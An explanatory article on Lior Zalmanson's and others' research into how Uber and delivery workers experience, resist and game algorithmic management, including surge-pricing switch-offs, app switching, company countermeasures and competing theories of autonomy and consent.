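# Lior Zalmanson on how workers resist and game algorithmic management

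## How does software manage a worker, and why does Zalmanson think this creates conflict?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' tasks: assigning work, monitoring it, evaluating it, setting pay and penalizing workers. Its best-known users are online labor platforms, companies whose apps connect workers with customers and set the terms of the work. The ride-hailing company Uber is the standard example.

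Lior Zalmanson is an associate professor at Tel Aviv University's Coller School of Management. He leads AIMLAB, a research group on artificial intelligence in management and labor, whose *Team* page also describes him as a digital artist and playwright. He has studied Uber drivers since 2016 with Mareike Möhlmann, who was then at the University of Warwick. Ola Henfridsson and Robert Wayne Gregory later joined them, so most of what he reports about drivers is joint work.

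The term "algorithmic management" predates their project. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues coined it in *Working with Machines* (2015) for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional devices that support them. Those devices matter because a company can't manage drivers by their ratings until it attaches a threshold and a penalty to them. Zalmanson's own definition is a little narrower. In an October 2020 Hebrew article, *כשהמחשב הופך לבוס*, which the university lists in English as *When Computers Become Your Boss*, he describes practices that junior managers used to carry out and that algorithms now apply directly to workers. Uber replaced the dispatcher and the station manager but kept the driver, whereas factory automation replaced manual labor.

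In *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a platform can use algorithms. Algorithmic matching pairs workers with customers, often at prices that move with supply and demand. Algorithmic control monitors, rates, rewards and punishes workers so that they follow the platform's rules. Earlier research had mostly looked at matching. Zalmanson contrasts Uber with older sites such as eBay, which displayed supply and demand and left buyers and sellers to complete the transaction themselves. Uber also follows the ride and checks that it meets company policy.

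### One shift, four features

Zalmanson's article lists four features that together distinguish this kind of management from earlier kinds. They are easiest to see in a single working day, such as that of an imaginary driver for uberX, Uber's basic service, in Savannah, Georgia, in September 2015. The rules she works under are real. Lee and colleagues documented them at about that time, as did Rosenblat and Stark (2016) in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*.

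An Uber driver decides when to start work, but once she opens the app, it constantly collects data. It reads her phone's location sensor, so Uber can learn when she picks people up, how fast she drives and which route she takes. Zalmanson concedes that managers have always watched workers, but he thinks the app takes this much further, partly because it is on the driver's own phone and can also gather data outside working hours.

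The software matches a driver with a passenger by weighing drivers, passengers and conditions across the whole city at once, which no dispatcher could do. When a request arrives, the driver has about 15 seconds to respond. Her screen shows the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, but not the destination or the fare. In the version Lee and colleagues describe, she can refuse only by letting the time run out. The map may also show areas shaded for surge pricing, where fares rise because ride requests exceed available drivers. The company uses surge pricing to draw drivers towards demand.

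Uber controls its drivers on a mass scale through the app. It required them to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%, so they could decline only one or two in every ten. A driver in Raleigh described accepting a request, driving fifteen minutes and finding that the passenger was going half a mile. "You're driving around blind," the driver told Rosenblat and Stark. A short trip could pay as little as the minimum fare, which was $5 in Savannah. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver at most $3.20 before fuel and other costs. Zalmanson notes that Uber can change any of these terms immediately for hundreds of thousands of drivers.

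At the end of the ride, the passenger gives the driver up to five stars. Sensors can record speed and lateness but are poor at measuring courtesy, and no manager is there to observe her, so the company relies on passengers to do the part of a supervisor's job that requires being in the car. The driver also rates the passenger, but the risks differ because she can lose the work if her own rating is low.

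Zalmanson considers automated decisions about individual workers the most important feature of management by software. A human manager who sees poor work usually asks for an explanation and may offer help. Uber's software can compare a driver's record with other drivers' records and with local supply and demand, then give her more jobs, fewer jobs or none. The decision takes effect at once, and she has very little means of contesting it. Some decisions are offers, as when Uber guaranteed selected drivers an hourly sum if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour, stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and kept a high rating. Uber did not disclose how it selected them.

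Zalmanson may overstate how much of the management was automated. He writes that algorithms make all the decisions about managing workers, but Lee and colleagues report that drivers with low scores could face "review or even immediate deactivation", and the word "review" suggests that a person sometimes looked at the case. The specific numbers are also out of date. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a later study of Uber drivers, collected 275 release notes for the company's app from October 2016 to September 2023.

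The imbalance of information lasts the whole shift. After nine months of research, Rosenblat and Stark's central finding was that Uber knew far more than its drivers about each ride and about the market, and that its control over them depended on this gap. Hiding a destination can stop drivers from refusing passengers who are going to particular neighbourhoods, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, but it also shifts the risk of an unprofitable trip onto the driver.

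### Three tensions

In Zalmanson's account, the conflict is between the freedom that attracts people to the job and the supervision they find there. Drivers told the researchers that they valued choosing their hours and breaks, and many had picked Uber because they did not want to answer to a manager. This fits the only available survey figure, which Rosenblat and Stark cite from a 2015 survey commissioned by Uber: 85% of respondents agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. But a driver can be warned or suspended for a traffic offence, a complaint about lateness, or declining a few rides because she wanted a rest. She then realises that she does have a boss. Zalmanson argues that the only autonomy she has left is deciding whether to keep working for Uber.

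Zalmanson told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that when he and Möhlmann asked drivers to name someone at Uber to whom they reported, "not a single one" could. Their only human contact was technical support. A driver who appears in Chicago Booth's *Uber and the Dark Arts of Algorithmic Management* describes this as a benefit because he has "nobody to answer to". Having no supervisor can be pleasant, but it also leaves drivers without a manager to ask when something goes wrong.

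A second source of strain is that drivers get steady work on unclear terms. A New York cab driver spends much of the day looking for passengers, while Uber's matching supplies them more or less continuously. In exchange, Uber drivers accept that they cannot see how the system allocates jobs or, in some cases, how it calculates pay. Ordinary fares were based on time and distance, but shared rides, which Uber sold as Uber Pool, used a much more complicated formula, and drivers were often surprised at how little they earned from them.

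Lee and colleagues give a good example of how opacity affects drivers. One driver received a request more than ten minutes away although he could see three other drivers close to the passenger. He concluded that the system had made a mistake and rejected the request. Another sometimes drove as far as 17 miles to a pick-up without resentment, because he reasoned that few drivers were out and he really was the closest. The difference was that he could make sense of the longer trip and the first driver could not make sense of the shorter one, and nothing on the screen helped either of them do so.

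Drivers' independence is also in tension with their wish for community. Taxi drivers meet at the station and know the dispatcher, but Uber drivers work alone, and Zalmanson says that many avoid talking to passengers in case it lowers their rating. Since 2019 passengers have been able to request a quiet ride in advance, so a driver can go a whole day without a conversation. Zalmanson also reports that Uber held few social activities for drivers and fought their attempts to organise. Drivers still found each other in airport waiting areas and on forums such as UberPeople, where they compared information and complained.

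The evidence on loneliness is more mixed than the evidence on opacity. Several drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues said meeting people mattered at least as much as the extra income. But 19 of the study's 21 drivers worked part time, and most drove for Lyft, either exclusively or alongside Uber. Lyft encouraged passengers to sit in front and greet the driver with a fist bump. Isolation may depend a good deal on how many hours a person drives and how the company designs its service.

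The 2021 paper uses more formal names for the tensions, calling them work execution, work compensation and work belonging. Execution corresponds closely to the Hebrew article's tension between freedom and supervision, and belonging to its tension between independence and community. Compensation corresponds less closely, because the article also includes uncertainty about which jobs a driver will get, as well as how much they will pay.

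### A freelancer's costs, an employee's supervision

Zalmanson argues that these strains appear together because Uber has mixed two forms of work. Freelancers sell their services in an open market, which gives them freedom and independence but also uncertainty. Employees accept supervision and give up some freedom in return for steady work, security, community and a defined place to work. Uber avoids paying for drivers' social benefits by treating them as freelancers, but it supervises them at least as closely as if they were employees.

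A New Jersey driver whom Rosenblat and Stark call Ron had an employee's obligation to accept work but a freelancer's risk. He did not want to spend three hours on an afternoon airport run for $40. "They tell us it's our choice whether to take a trip or not," he said, and he asked how Uber could then penalise drivers for choosing. A real freelancer could turn the job down, while an employee would have to take it but would normally be paid for the three hours.

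Uber publicly claimed to sell technology. Rosenblat and Stark quote a legal brief in which the company said it made its money "from licensing software", and they note that its contract with British drivers called them customers. Drivers also move between the roles of independent worker and employee. According to Zalmanson, most saw themselves as independent, so they thought it legitimate to work around the app, while others went to court to be recognized as employees. The 2021 paper therefore sorts drivers' responses into market-like and organization-like.

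This account persuasively explains why drivers feel cheated as well as tired, but the mixed contract is probably not the only cause of conflict. Welcman and Zalmanson (2025), in *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management*, found conflicts over work allocation, pacing and performance assessment even at a public transport service that employs its drivers. Zalmanson's earlier wording is consistent with this, since he says only that the features of algorithmic management sometimes produce the tensions and sometimes intensify them. He also mentions a few places where courts had already obliged Uber to employ drivers conventionally. Comparing drivers there with drivers elsewhere, who use much the same app, would be a good way to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the contract.

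### What the Uber studies can and cannot show

In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used driver interviews and forum posts to describe the paradox between workers' sense of autonomy and the system's need for control. Möhlmann writes in *Algorithmic management learning from Uber's woes*, a Warwick Business School article, that the research followed drivers in London and New York. In a 2020 account, Zalmanson adds that the team also made observations during rides and read hundreds of conversations between drivers. For the 2021 paper, the researchers also interviewed Uber executives and engineers. They built a grounded theory from this material, meaning that they developed their categories from what people said and did instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

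This design is well suited to showing how drivers understand their work. It can establish that a practice exists and uncover the reasoning behind it, which a log of accepted and declined rides would not reveal. Interviews with engineers offer some check on drivers' theories about the software. Without such a check, a driver's belief that the system made an error is evidence of how the driver sees the system, but only weak evidence of how it works. The finding about supervisors needs the same care because it shows how the company looked to drivers. Uber and Lyft did have human managers, a few in each city by Lee and colleagues' account, each far removed from the hundreds or thousands of drivers they oversaw.

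The studies cannot show how common any feeling or behaviour is, because the drivers were not a random sample of Uber's workforce. Rosenblat and Stark, who used about 1,350 items from their forum research and seven in-depth interviews, warned that people who post may hold stronger opinions than other drivers or may have gone online because they had a problem.

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* started from 977,833 posts on the UberPeople forum, alongside 22 interviews with 18 drivers. It narrowed the posts to 21,047 by requiring at least one word associated with algorithmic management and one associated with contesting it, such as "strike" or "bypass". This is a sensible way to find resistance and study its forms, but even a larger set of posts selected this way couldn't show that most drivers resist, because the filter removes the posts of those who don't. Estimating how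 common resistance is would require a random sample of drivers or Uber's own records.

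## How do drivers resist, work around and game the app?

Zalmanson and his co-authors have classified drivers' responses three times. Möhlmann and Zalmanson first listed them in their 2017 conference paper, and Zalmanson shortened the list in his 2020 Hebrew article. The 2021 paper with Henfridsson and Gregory replaced the single list with two groups, market-like and organization-like responses.

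| Year | Responses | What the version adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Guessing, resisting, switching, gaming | Counts working out the rules as a response |
| 2020 | Blocking, switching, gaming | Keeps only what drivers do about the app |
| 2021 | Market-like: bypassing, switching. Organization-like: striking, embracing | Includes acceptance, and feedback into the system |

The categories changed little between 2017 and 2020. "Blocking" is a more specific name for "resisting" and means that the driver refuses some part of what the app sends. "Guessing" was dropped, perhaps because a driver who has a theory about the app hasn't yet acted on it.

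The 2021 version is a bigger revision. It adds embracing, which means going along with the system, a response the earlier lists left out. According to *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, it also adds that the platform feeds drivers' responses back into its own system. Declining a ride can therefore change what the driver gets next.

Turning off the app can belong to either half of the 2021 scheme, depending on the purpose. On 8 May 2019 drivers around the world turned off their apps for part or all of the day, in a protest meant to sway the companies' managers on pay and drivers' lack of employee status. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) describes that strike alongside a group of airport drivers who turned off their apps for a few minutes only to push up the fare.

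### From forum talk to refused rides

In a statement quoted by Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, the researchers explained that drivers shared their guesses on the UberPeople forum, where other drivers often echoed them, "creating an urge to act". One such guess, according to the University of Warwick's press release of August 2017, was that Uber stopped sending rides to drivers who were close to earning a bonus. The evidence shows only that drivers believed this, not that Uber did it.

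Rosenblat and Stark independently found drivers using forums in this way in 2014 and 2015. Drivers traded tips, compared screenshots and argued over differences between the passenger's app and their own. Two drivers who compare screenshots can see things that each would otherwise have to guess.

The best tricks may not appear on public forums, though. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* cites a driver who worked for Uber from 2015 to 2021 and said that nobody could explain on the forum how they were making money, because the companies had people reading it. He had to find private groups. If he was right, studies of forums will tend to find tactics that drivers no longer mind the company knowing about.

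Refusal is easiest to see with UberPool, the shared-ride service. Drivers had to agree to carry shared rides or risk a ban, and they disliked making detours to pick up extra passengers. According to Henfridsson, quoted in the University of Warwick release, some ignored the requests. Others accepted the first passenger and then logged off so that the app couldn't add a second. One driver wrote that he stopped getting requests after ignoring them for two or three days, and hadn't had one in months. "I guess uber thinks they are punishing me," he added. His explanation is a guess, but this is a small example of the feedback in the 2021 paper, and here it gave the driver what he wanted.

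Drivers also pressure each other. In a later forum post, one member told drivers to refuse extra stops for UberPool passengers and called anyone who made them "part of the problem". Another member thought a low acceptance rate would bring "intimidating emails" but probably not deactivation, unless Uber had another complaint.

Drivers also switch between companies' apps. Zalmanson describes drivers who carry several phones, each running a different company's app, and decide after every trip which app to use for the next passenger and which to turn off. Henfridsson said that most of the drivers in the study also used services such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, taking "whoever provides a ride first". This is probably the best-supported of the tactics, because drivers were describing their own routine and had little reason to exaggerate it. Solman remarks that anyone who has talked to enough Uber drivers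 already knows about it.

The evidence for gaming is more uneven. In Zalmanson's example, drivers looked for a way to put a passenger out at the start of a trip, by reporting the person as a problem, before the passenger could rate them. He does not say that they found one. He also mentions, without listing them, more serious acts that Uber treats as grounds for ending its relationship with a driver.

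The posts in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* are more detailed:

- Uber let drivers set a destination and receive only requests in that direction, but limited them to two uses a day. One driver noticed that a use counted only if he arrived with the filter still on. He switched it off a few minutes before arriving and used it "many times every day".
- Another driver described hiding from a passenger who had moved from the pick-up point, waiting five minutes and cancelling to collect the no-show fee.
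- A third threatened to release software that would report a long route to Uber while the driver took a short one.

The study labels the last of these "Driver engages in GPS spoofing", but in the post it prints, the writer only threatens to do this if Uber extends a new surge system nationwide. The study may well have had other posts from drivers who did it.

### Why drivers thought it was fair

According to Zalmanson, most drivers thought these tactics were legitimate because they saw themselves as independent. That justifies refusing jobs and using rival apps, as any freelancer may, but it is a weaker defence of inventing complaints about passengers or hiding from them, because self-employed workers can still cheat their customers.

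Drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, gave a different justification to the local television station WJLA in 2019, saying that Uber paid too little to cover their expenses and took 35% to 40% of the fare. Employees could make the same complaint. Lyft disputed the complaint, telling Youn that most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour.

Zalmanson told Youn that drivers hear Uber call them "partners" while it raises its commission, and that they can't see how its system makes decisions. He said that when drivers think those decisions are meant to cut their pay, gaming the system sometimes restores a feeling of control, but that Uber's surveillance leaves them little room to do it.

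Whether logging off together seems fair depends on whether drivers are seen as employees or as independent businesses. Salon (2019) called the airport tactic "a solidarity action", which is how one might describe employees withholding their labour. In *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, Tripathy, Bai and Heese use the term "collusion", which describes independent sellers acting together to raise a price. That less flattering term fits better when drivers defend themselves as independent businesses.

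### The arithmetic of a switch-off

Suppose 20 drivers are waiting near a station and 15 people want rides at £10 each. If every driver is logged on, each has a 15 in 20 chance of a trip and will earn £7.50 on average. Now all 20 log off. The software registers a shortage and doubles the fare to £20, and a third of the riders give up. When the drivers log on again, 10 riders remain, so each driver has a 10 in 20 chance of earning £20, an average of £10.

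More generally, suppose there are N drivers and D requests at a fare of p, with at least as many drivers as requests. Each driver can expect D × p ÷ N in fares. If the fare is multiplied by m and a share s of the riders stay, this becomes m × s × D × p ÷ N, so the tactic pays if m × s is greater than 1. In the example, m × s is 2 × ⅔, or about 1.33. Doubling the fare pays as long as more than half the riders stay. The calculation assumes that drivers' pay rises in proportion to the fare and that they lose nothing by waiting.

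The tactic depends on drivers not logging back on early. Once the fare reaches £20, a driver who logs on while the other 19 are still logged off is certain to get a £20 trip, instead of having a one in two chance of it. The other 19 can work this out too, and if they expect someone to log on early, they have much less reason to log off at all.

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem as a game between two drivers. A driver who stays online while the other logs off is sure of a customer, but she also keeps the fare from rising fully, so cheating pays less than in the 20-driver example, where the fare had already doubled. The table applies the paper's formula to invented figures, assuming an ordinary fare of £10 and that no riders leave when the fare rises. The four middle columns show one driver's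 expected earnings.

| Average requests | Maximum surge | Both stay on | Stays on alone | Goes off alone | Both go off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | £5 | £6.00 | £10.83 | £2.17 | £9.00 | Both stay on |
| 1.5 | £10 | £7.50 | £13.33 | £6.67 | £15.00 | Depends on trust |
| 1.9 | £10 | £9.50 | £14.74 | £13.26 | £19.00 | Both go off |

With 1.2 requests, the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both logged off, but each earns more by staying on, whatever the other does. With 1.5, logging off is the better choice only for a driver who trusts the other to log off too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With 1.9, there is nearly enough work for both, so a driver loses little by logging off and doesn't need to trust the other. If riders do leave as the fare rises, logging off is worthwhile under fewer conditions.

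People build trust more easily when they can see each other. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a Los Angeles driver who in 2016 wanted people to take turns holding a sign at the airport entrance that read "stay logged off until 2.5x".

Even when every driver in a group cooperates, the group may lose money. In Yu and colleagues' model, the price climbs gradually while the drivers are offline and falls once they all return, until it is low enough for them to log off again. Some drivers get trips near the peak price, but many get them as the price falls. Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern can be stable, with no driver gaining by acting differently. They also prove that in a sufficiently dense market, it leaves drivers as a group worse off than a steady price would, because drivers earn less from trips and spend more time waiting. Riders may even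 pay less on average.

Yu and colleagues use this result to challenge Möhlmann and Zalmanson's claim that gaming helps drivers regain autonomy. The challenge is fair, since a driver can feel more in control while earning less. But their steady price is the one a platform would choose if it wanted the best total outcome for riders and drivers. Drivers whose company sets a price that is worse for them might gain more from a switch-off than the theorem suggests.

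### Talked about, tried, successful?

The switch-off became the best-known finding of the Uber research in August 2017, months before the conference, when the University of Warwick announced in a press release that drivers "organise mass 'switch-offs'". The finding drew on the London and New York interviews and 1,012 posts from UberPeople. In one exchange quoted in the release, a driver urged others, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When someone warned that Uber would find out, he replied that the company already knew, because "it happens every week".

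In *Not fare*, Bridge reported the study for The Times under a headline about drivers who "gang up to exploit passengers". Uber replied that the research relied on drivers' comments, and that many of these were untrue. A spokesman said the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Uber had a point about the evidence. The drivers' thread shows that they discussed a switch-off and that one of them said it happened weekly, but it can't show that anyone logged off or that a fare changed. Yu and colleagues date the thread to 2015, so it was also older than the coverage suggested.

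The researchers have described the finding with different degrees of confidence. In her Warwick Business School article, Möhlmann writes of mass switch-offs "leading to a shortage of rides in certain areas and a subsequent price surge". Zalmanson was more cautious in 2019, when he told Youn that the team had found "some incidents where drivers attempted to coordinate online", in this case by avoiding certain areas, and that only Uber could detect such patterns with anything near certainty. His wording better fits the team's evidence, which came from forum posts and interviews.

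In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* gave good evidence that drivers tried to cause surges. It described 120 to 150 drivers in a waiting lot who turned off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. One driver explained that they knew when the planes landed and logged off five minutes before. The surge would reach "$10, $12, sometimes $19", and then they logged back on. Uber repeated its 2017 denial almost word for word.

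It is less clear how far the practice spread. WJLA found no evidence of it at the Washington area's other two large airports, according to Salon. A month later, Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reported drivers' claims that it was happening across the country. One of those drivers ran a driving channel with more than 20,000 subscribers, so he had an audience to entertain.

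Schröder and colleagues provide the best independent test of whether fares moved. They recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019, checking each route every 2 to 30 seconds over several days. For trips from Reagan National, they separated the base cost, which depends on time and distance, from the surge fee. In the evenings the base cost was flat, but the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back. The jumps did not follow demand, which the researchers estimated from the number of seats on arriving planes. The peaks were all the same height because Uber had capped the surge there after the press reports, although it had called the practice neither widespread nor permitted.

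The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They split each route's minute-by-minute price changes into slow ones, which reflect traffic, and fast ones, which reflect surges. They picked out places where the fast changes were large and frequent. Six locations resembled Reagan National: two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, credit the paper with documenting anomalous shortages at 137 locations, but 137 is the number of routes the researchers examined.

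This is strong evidence about prices but weaker evidence about what drivers did. Schröder and colleagues could not see how many drivers were online, and they acknowledge that their results do not prove drivers caused every surge at the six places. Yu and colleagues cite work by Freund and van Ryzin in which the pricing mechanism itself produces supply cycles, without drivers colluding. The airport data also don't quite fit what one driver told WJLA. If drivers timed their switch-offs to landings, one would expect some connection between landings and surges. However, the paper's check looked for surges that came after a landing, so it could have missed those that began just before.

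There is conclusive evidence that drivers discussed switch-offs, very good evidence that some drivers at one airport carried them out, and fairly good evidence that the fare there rose as a result. None of these studies measured whether the drivers took home more money at the end of the night.

### Would it work now?

Drivers probably can't game surge pricing the way they once did. One driver, who had to look for tips in private groups, told researchers in 2022 that he used to go where a surge was about to start and turn on his app once it had. Drivers also pushed up surges by staying offline, which worked "in small periods of time until the algorithm adjusts". After that, he said, drivers who had waited sometimes couldn't sign on, or the surge didn't appear. He eventually gave up driving.

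Changes in fares also make it less certain that a switch-off would raise drivers' pay. Drivers once received a fixed percentage of what the passenger paid, so a higher fare meant higher pay, but the split is now more complicated. There is also not always a single fare for drivers to push up. Consumer Reports (2026) found that volunteers who looked up the same route at the same moment saw prices that differed by as much as 50% on some routes. These changes don't prove that a switch-off would fail today, but the price data that Schröder and colleagues collected are more than seven years old.

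Uber told WUSA9, a Washington television station, that drivers can see exactly how much they will make and where they are going before they accept a trip. A driver who sees the pay for each job can refuse low offers without logging off, and a group of drivers can agree on a minimum. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 report that many drivers for the food-delivery company DoorDash were collectively declining every delivery until the company offered at least $7.

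## Does pushing back restore autonomy, and why do some people comply?

Möhlmann and Zalmanson's 2017 abstract, which AIM Lab reprints, presents drivers' tactics for getting around the app as ways to "regain their autonomy". Autonomy here means being able to decide when, how and on what terms to work. Uber drivers already choose their hours, so the claim must mostly concern how they work and on what terms. A trick that raises tonight's fare improves a driver's terms for one night. To count as regained autonomy, the improvement should last, or at least be repeatable.

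### Who is able to resist

Jennifer Jiang, Martin Wiener, Alexander Benlian and Martin Adam examined the question most closely in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* (2026). They used forum posts, driver interviews, app release notes and 167 YouTube videos about ride-hailing. They also showed an early version of their theory to a panel of 15 drivers and asked what was wrong with it.

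They dispute two assumptions in earlier research, that drivers who feel constrained will push back and that all drivers can use the same tactics. In their account, a driver first judges whether her situation has improved or worsened, then looks for the means to respond. She can learn how the algorithm works, often from other drivers; find alternatives in the market, such as a second platform; or build up a voice through records, contacts or an organisation. One driver they interviewed was using an app from a drivers' cooperative to gather trip data and "prove exactly how exploited they are".

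The researchers group drivers' responses into self-optimizing, distancing and confronting. Self-optimizing means looking for an advantage within the system, by choosing rides or using a loophole. Distancing means depending less on one platform, and confronting means openly challenging the company through complaints, lawsuits or protests.

The driver who had to find private groups to learn the surge tricks illustrates why constraint alone doesn't explain resistance. Uber already hid destinations from him when he started, but he accepted this because the pay "was enough". He looked for tricks only after fares fell, although the app was no more opaque than before.

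Zalmanson and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that tensions "trigger" drivers' responses, a direct link of the kind that Jiang and her colleagues reject. The criticism is only partly fair, since the 2021 list of responses includes embracing the system as well as resisting it. But the list doesn't explain why one driver embraces the app and another switches to Lyft. A plausible explanation is that drivers differ in what they know and what other work they can get.

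Adam says in the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that a lack of resistance does not automatically mean consent. Some people can't afford to resist. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) cites research on workers who were frustrated with the system but did nothing about it, often because they depended on the income and feared a penalty.

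The Uber study, however, includes few such people. The researchers recruited through the UberPeople forum, driver advocacy groups and other interviewees, and 14 of the 18 drivers had driven for at least four years, so almost by definition they had contacts and experience. This recruitment was most likely to miss drivers who never found the forum or gave up after two months, who would be the best evidence of what it is like to lack the means to resist.

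### What happens to a loophole

Drivers can see that a trick has stopped working but not why. To get management's perspective, Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, including engineers and data scientists, who had worked at a total of ten food and grocery delivery companies.

The managers often discovered a trick by luck, sometimes a week or two late, because a number looked odd. In other cases they noticed only after couriers across a whole market had started using it. This makes it harder for gaming to help workers as a group, because as couriers tell each other about a trick and more of them use it, it becomes more visible in the company's data.

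When managers notice what workers are doing, they decide whether to treat it as gaming, fraud or a labour protest, and whether it is worth stopping. At one company, couriers kept rejecting an order because the software raised the fee when nobody took it. The company capped the fee at £45, and if couriers keep refusing an order for more than 15 minutes, it now tells the customer that no riders are available. The company also found couriers marking food as delivered when it wasn't, so it introduced a two-digit code that the courier has to enter at the handover. A manager said the rate of such cases fell from about 2% to about 0.2%. The company also makes couriers pass regular facial recognition checks to stop people renting out or swapping accounts.

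Dasgupta and colleagues conclude from this that workers unwittingly help build the system that controls them. Workers find the gaps and the company closes them, so gaming becomes a kind of unpaid testing. The new rules also apply to couriers who never gamed the system.

The argument about the direction of change is persuasive, but the harm to other couriers varies widely. A £45 ceiling on a takeaway delivery would seldom affect someone who accepts ordinary orders, while a face check or handover code takes a little of everyone's time. Some of the paper's examples of algoactivism, such as placing fake orders with a restaurant's help, would also be fraud in any line of work, and companies would have closed those gaps whether a person or an algorithm managed the couriers.

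Companies also don't close every gap. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his company knew about a lot of fraud and "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". Another said that when the company stops one thing, "another door will open up". These admissions are more credible than the managers' success stories, because managers have a reason to describe their countermeasures as successful.

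In the 2021 paper, Zalmanson and his co-authors had already written that drivers' responses feed back into the platform's system. The interviews with managers suggest that this happens in two ways. Software can react to one person's record within hours, as when a delivery company blocks a courier for "a couple of hours" after a suspicious transaction. Staff can also change the rules for everyone, which takes longer and depends on budgets, lawyers and arguments between departments. One anti-fraud manager described constant friction with the managers in charge of individual countries, who wanted growth.

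The same thing seems to have happened in ride-hailing. Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the press reports, and the driver who had learned to chase surges made "a decent amount of money", by his account, only until Uber changed the system. Gaming gave him control over his earnings for a while, but he had no say in how long it lasted, because that depended on whether Uber noticed the trick and thought it worth fixing.

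Some tactics survive because the company can't see them. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman drew on 189 interviews and three years of observation at a ride-hailing company and a freelancing site. They found that workers have the most room to resist before a job begins, when only the matching software is involved. Workers have less room once a customer is watching, and less still at each later stage. On this evidence, a driver can gain more autonomy over which jobs she takes than over how she does them.

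Adam thinks open confrontation can achieve something more lasting if it leads to new institutions or regulation, whereas he calls self-optimizing a "cat-and-mouse game". Dasgupta and colleagues reach a similar view from the managers' side, because a strike is harder to fix with software. One manager said that "no automated system can fix it" and that the company was open to talks with unions.

The direct cost of a strike may be tiny, though. A manager put the loss from one just before Valentine's Day at about 13,000, "which is like peanuts". Companies also prepare for strikes. When too few riders are online, one company's software removes busy restaurants from the app, so customers have fewer choices rather than late deliveries.

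Protests are at least becoming better organised. Wurm, Matthiesen and colleagues (2025), in *From Connective to Collective Action*, analysed more than 380,000 UberPeople posts from ten years. They found a shift from connective action, in which individuals link up loosely online, to collective action, which relies more on organisation and a shared identity. The protests became more global and drew more press coverage. Greater coverage doesn't show that protesters won better pay, however, and the managers who spoke to Dasgupta and colleagues described talks with strikers but no particular concession.

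### Small choices that keep drivers working

Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton School, interprets the same tactics very differently. She spent seven years studying ride-hailing for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) and was surprised by how many drivers said they liked the work and found choice in it. In *When Your Boss is a Computer Program*, an earlier account of her research, she says she had interviewed 100 drivers and had herself driven for ride-hailing companies for two years.

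Cameron divides what drivers do into engagement tactics, in which they follow the app's suggestions, and deviance tactics, in which they manipulate their input to it. She argues that both lead drivers to see themselves as skilful and produce consent, by which she means "active, enthusiastic participation" that serves the company's interests.

The mechanism is a series of small decisions. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Each interaction offers a small choice, "but it is very real". A driver who declines several rides to push up the surge feels that she is beating the system, but she is still working, and the company's main concern is having drivers available.

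The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1970s. Machinists there made a game of beating their piece-rate targets, which they called "making out". The game made dull work bearable and gave them a reason to work hard under rules they hadn't written. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that this doesn't describe algorithmic management, because AI at work generally brings more surveillance and opaque decisions instead of consent. That claim is about workplaces in general, so Cameron may still be right about ride-hailing, where drivers choose their hours and have more decisions to turn into a game.

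Cameron and Zalmanson agree more than they appear to. Zalmanson said in 2019 that gaming sometimes restores a *feeling* of control. Cameron would accept that, and she adds that the feeling is useful to the company. The surge-chasing driver fits her account fairly well, since he kept driving while the tricks worked and left when they stopped. But he also earned more from them, which is a good reason to stay, and he had no illusions about Uber, telling the researchers that the company "didn't have your best interest at heart".

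Some tactics fit Cameron's account badly. A driver who takes a trip for Lyft isn't available to Uber, and one who hides from a passenger to collect a cancellation fee isn't serving the company's interests. The theory is also hard to test. If a driver consents both when she follows the rules and when she bends them, it isn't clear what besides leaving would count as not consenting. Researchers could compare how long gamers and rule-followers stay with a platform and what each group earns per hour. If gamers stayed longer without earning more, Cameron's reading would look much stronger.

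### When the app doesn't feel like a boss

Oppegaard (2026), in *Dependence and non-intervention*, found taxi drivers in Oslo who hardly faced the problem of regaining autonomy. The platforms' management was opaque, unpredictable and not open to negotiation, as in the Uber studies, but the drivers stressed their flexibility and did not necessarily experience the app as control.

Oppegaard gives two reasons. Drivers in Oslo could work for several platforms and find passengers outside them, so they did not depend on any one company. The platforms also influenced drivers mainly through the market, by affecting which jobs were available and what they paid, and did not interfere in how drivers did the job. His study can't separate the two reasons because the drivers had both advantages. Studying drivers who use several apps but work under a more intrusive platform, or the reverse, would help separate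 them.

The first reason involves switching, which Zalmanson lists as a response to conflict with the app. In Oslo, however, being able to switch seems to have prevented much of that conflict. Jiang and her colleagues would call this ability a market resource, and a driver who has it may never need to use it against anyone.

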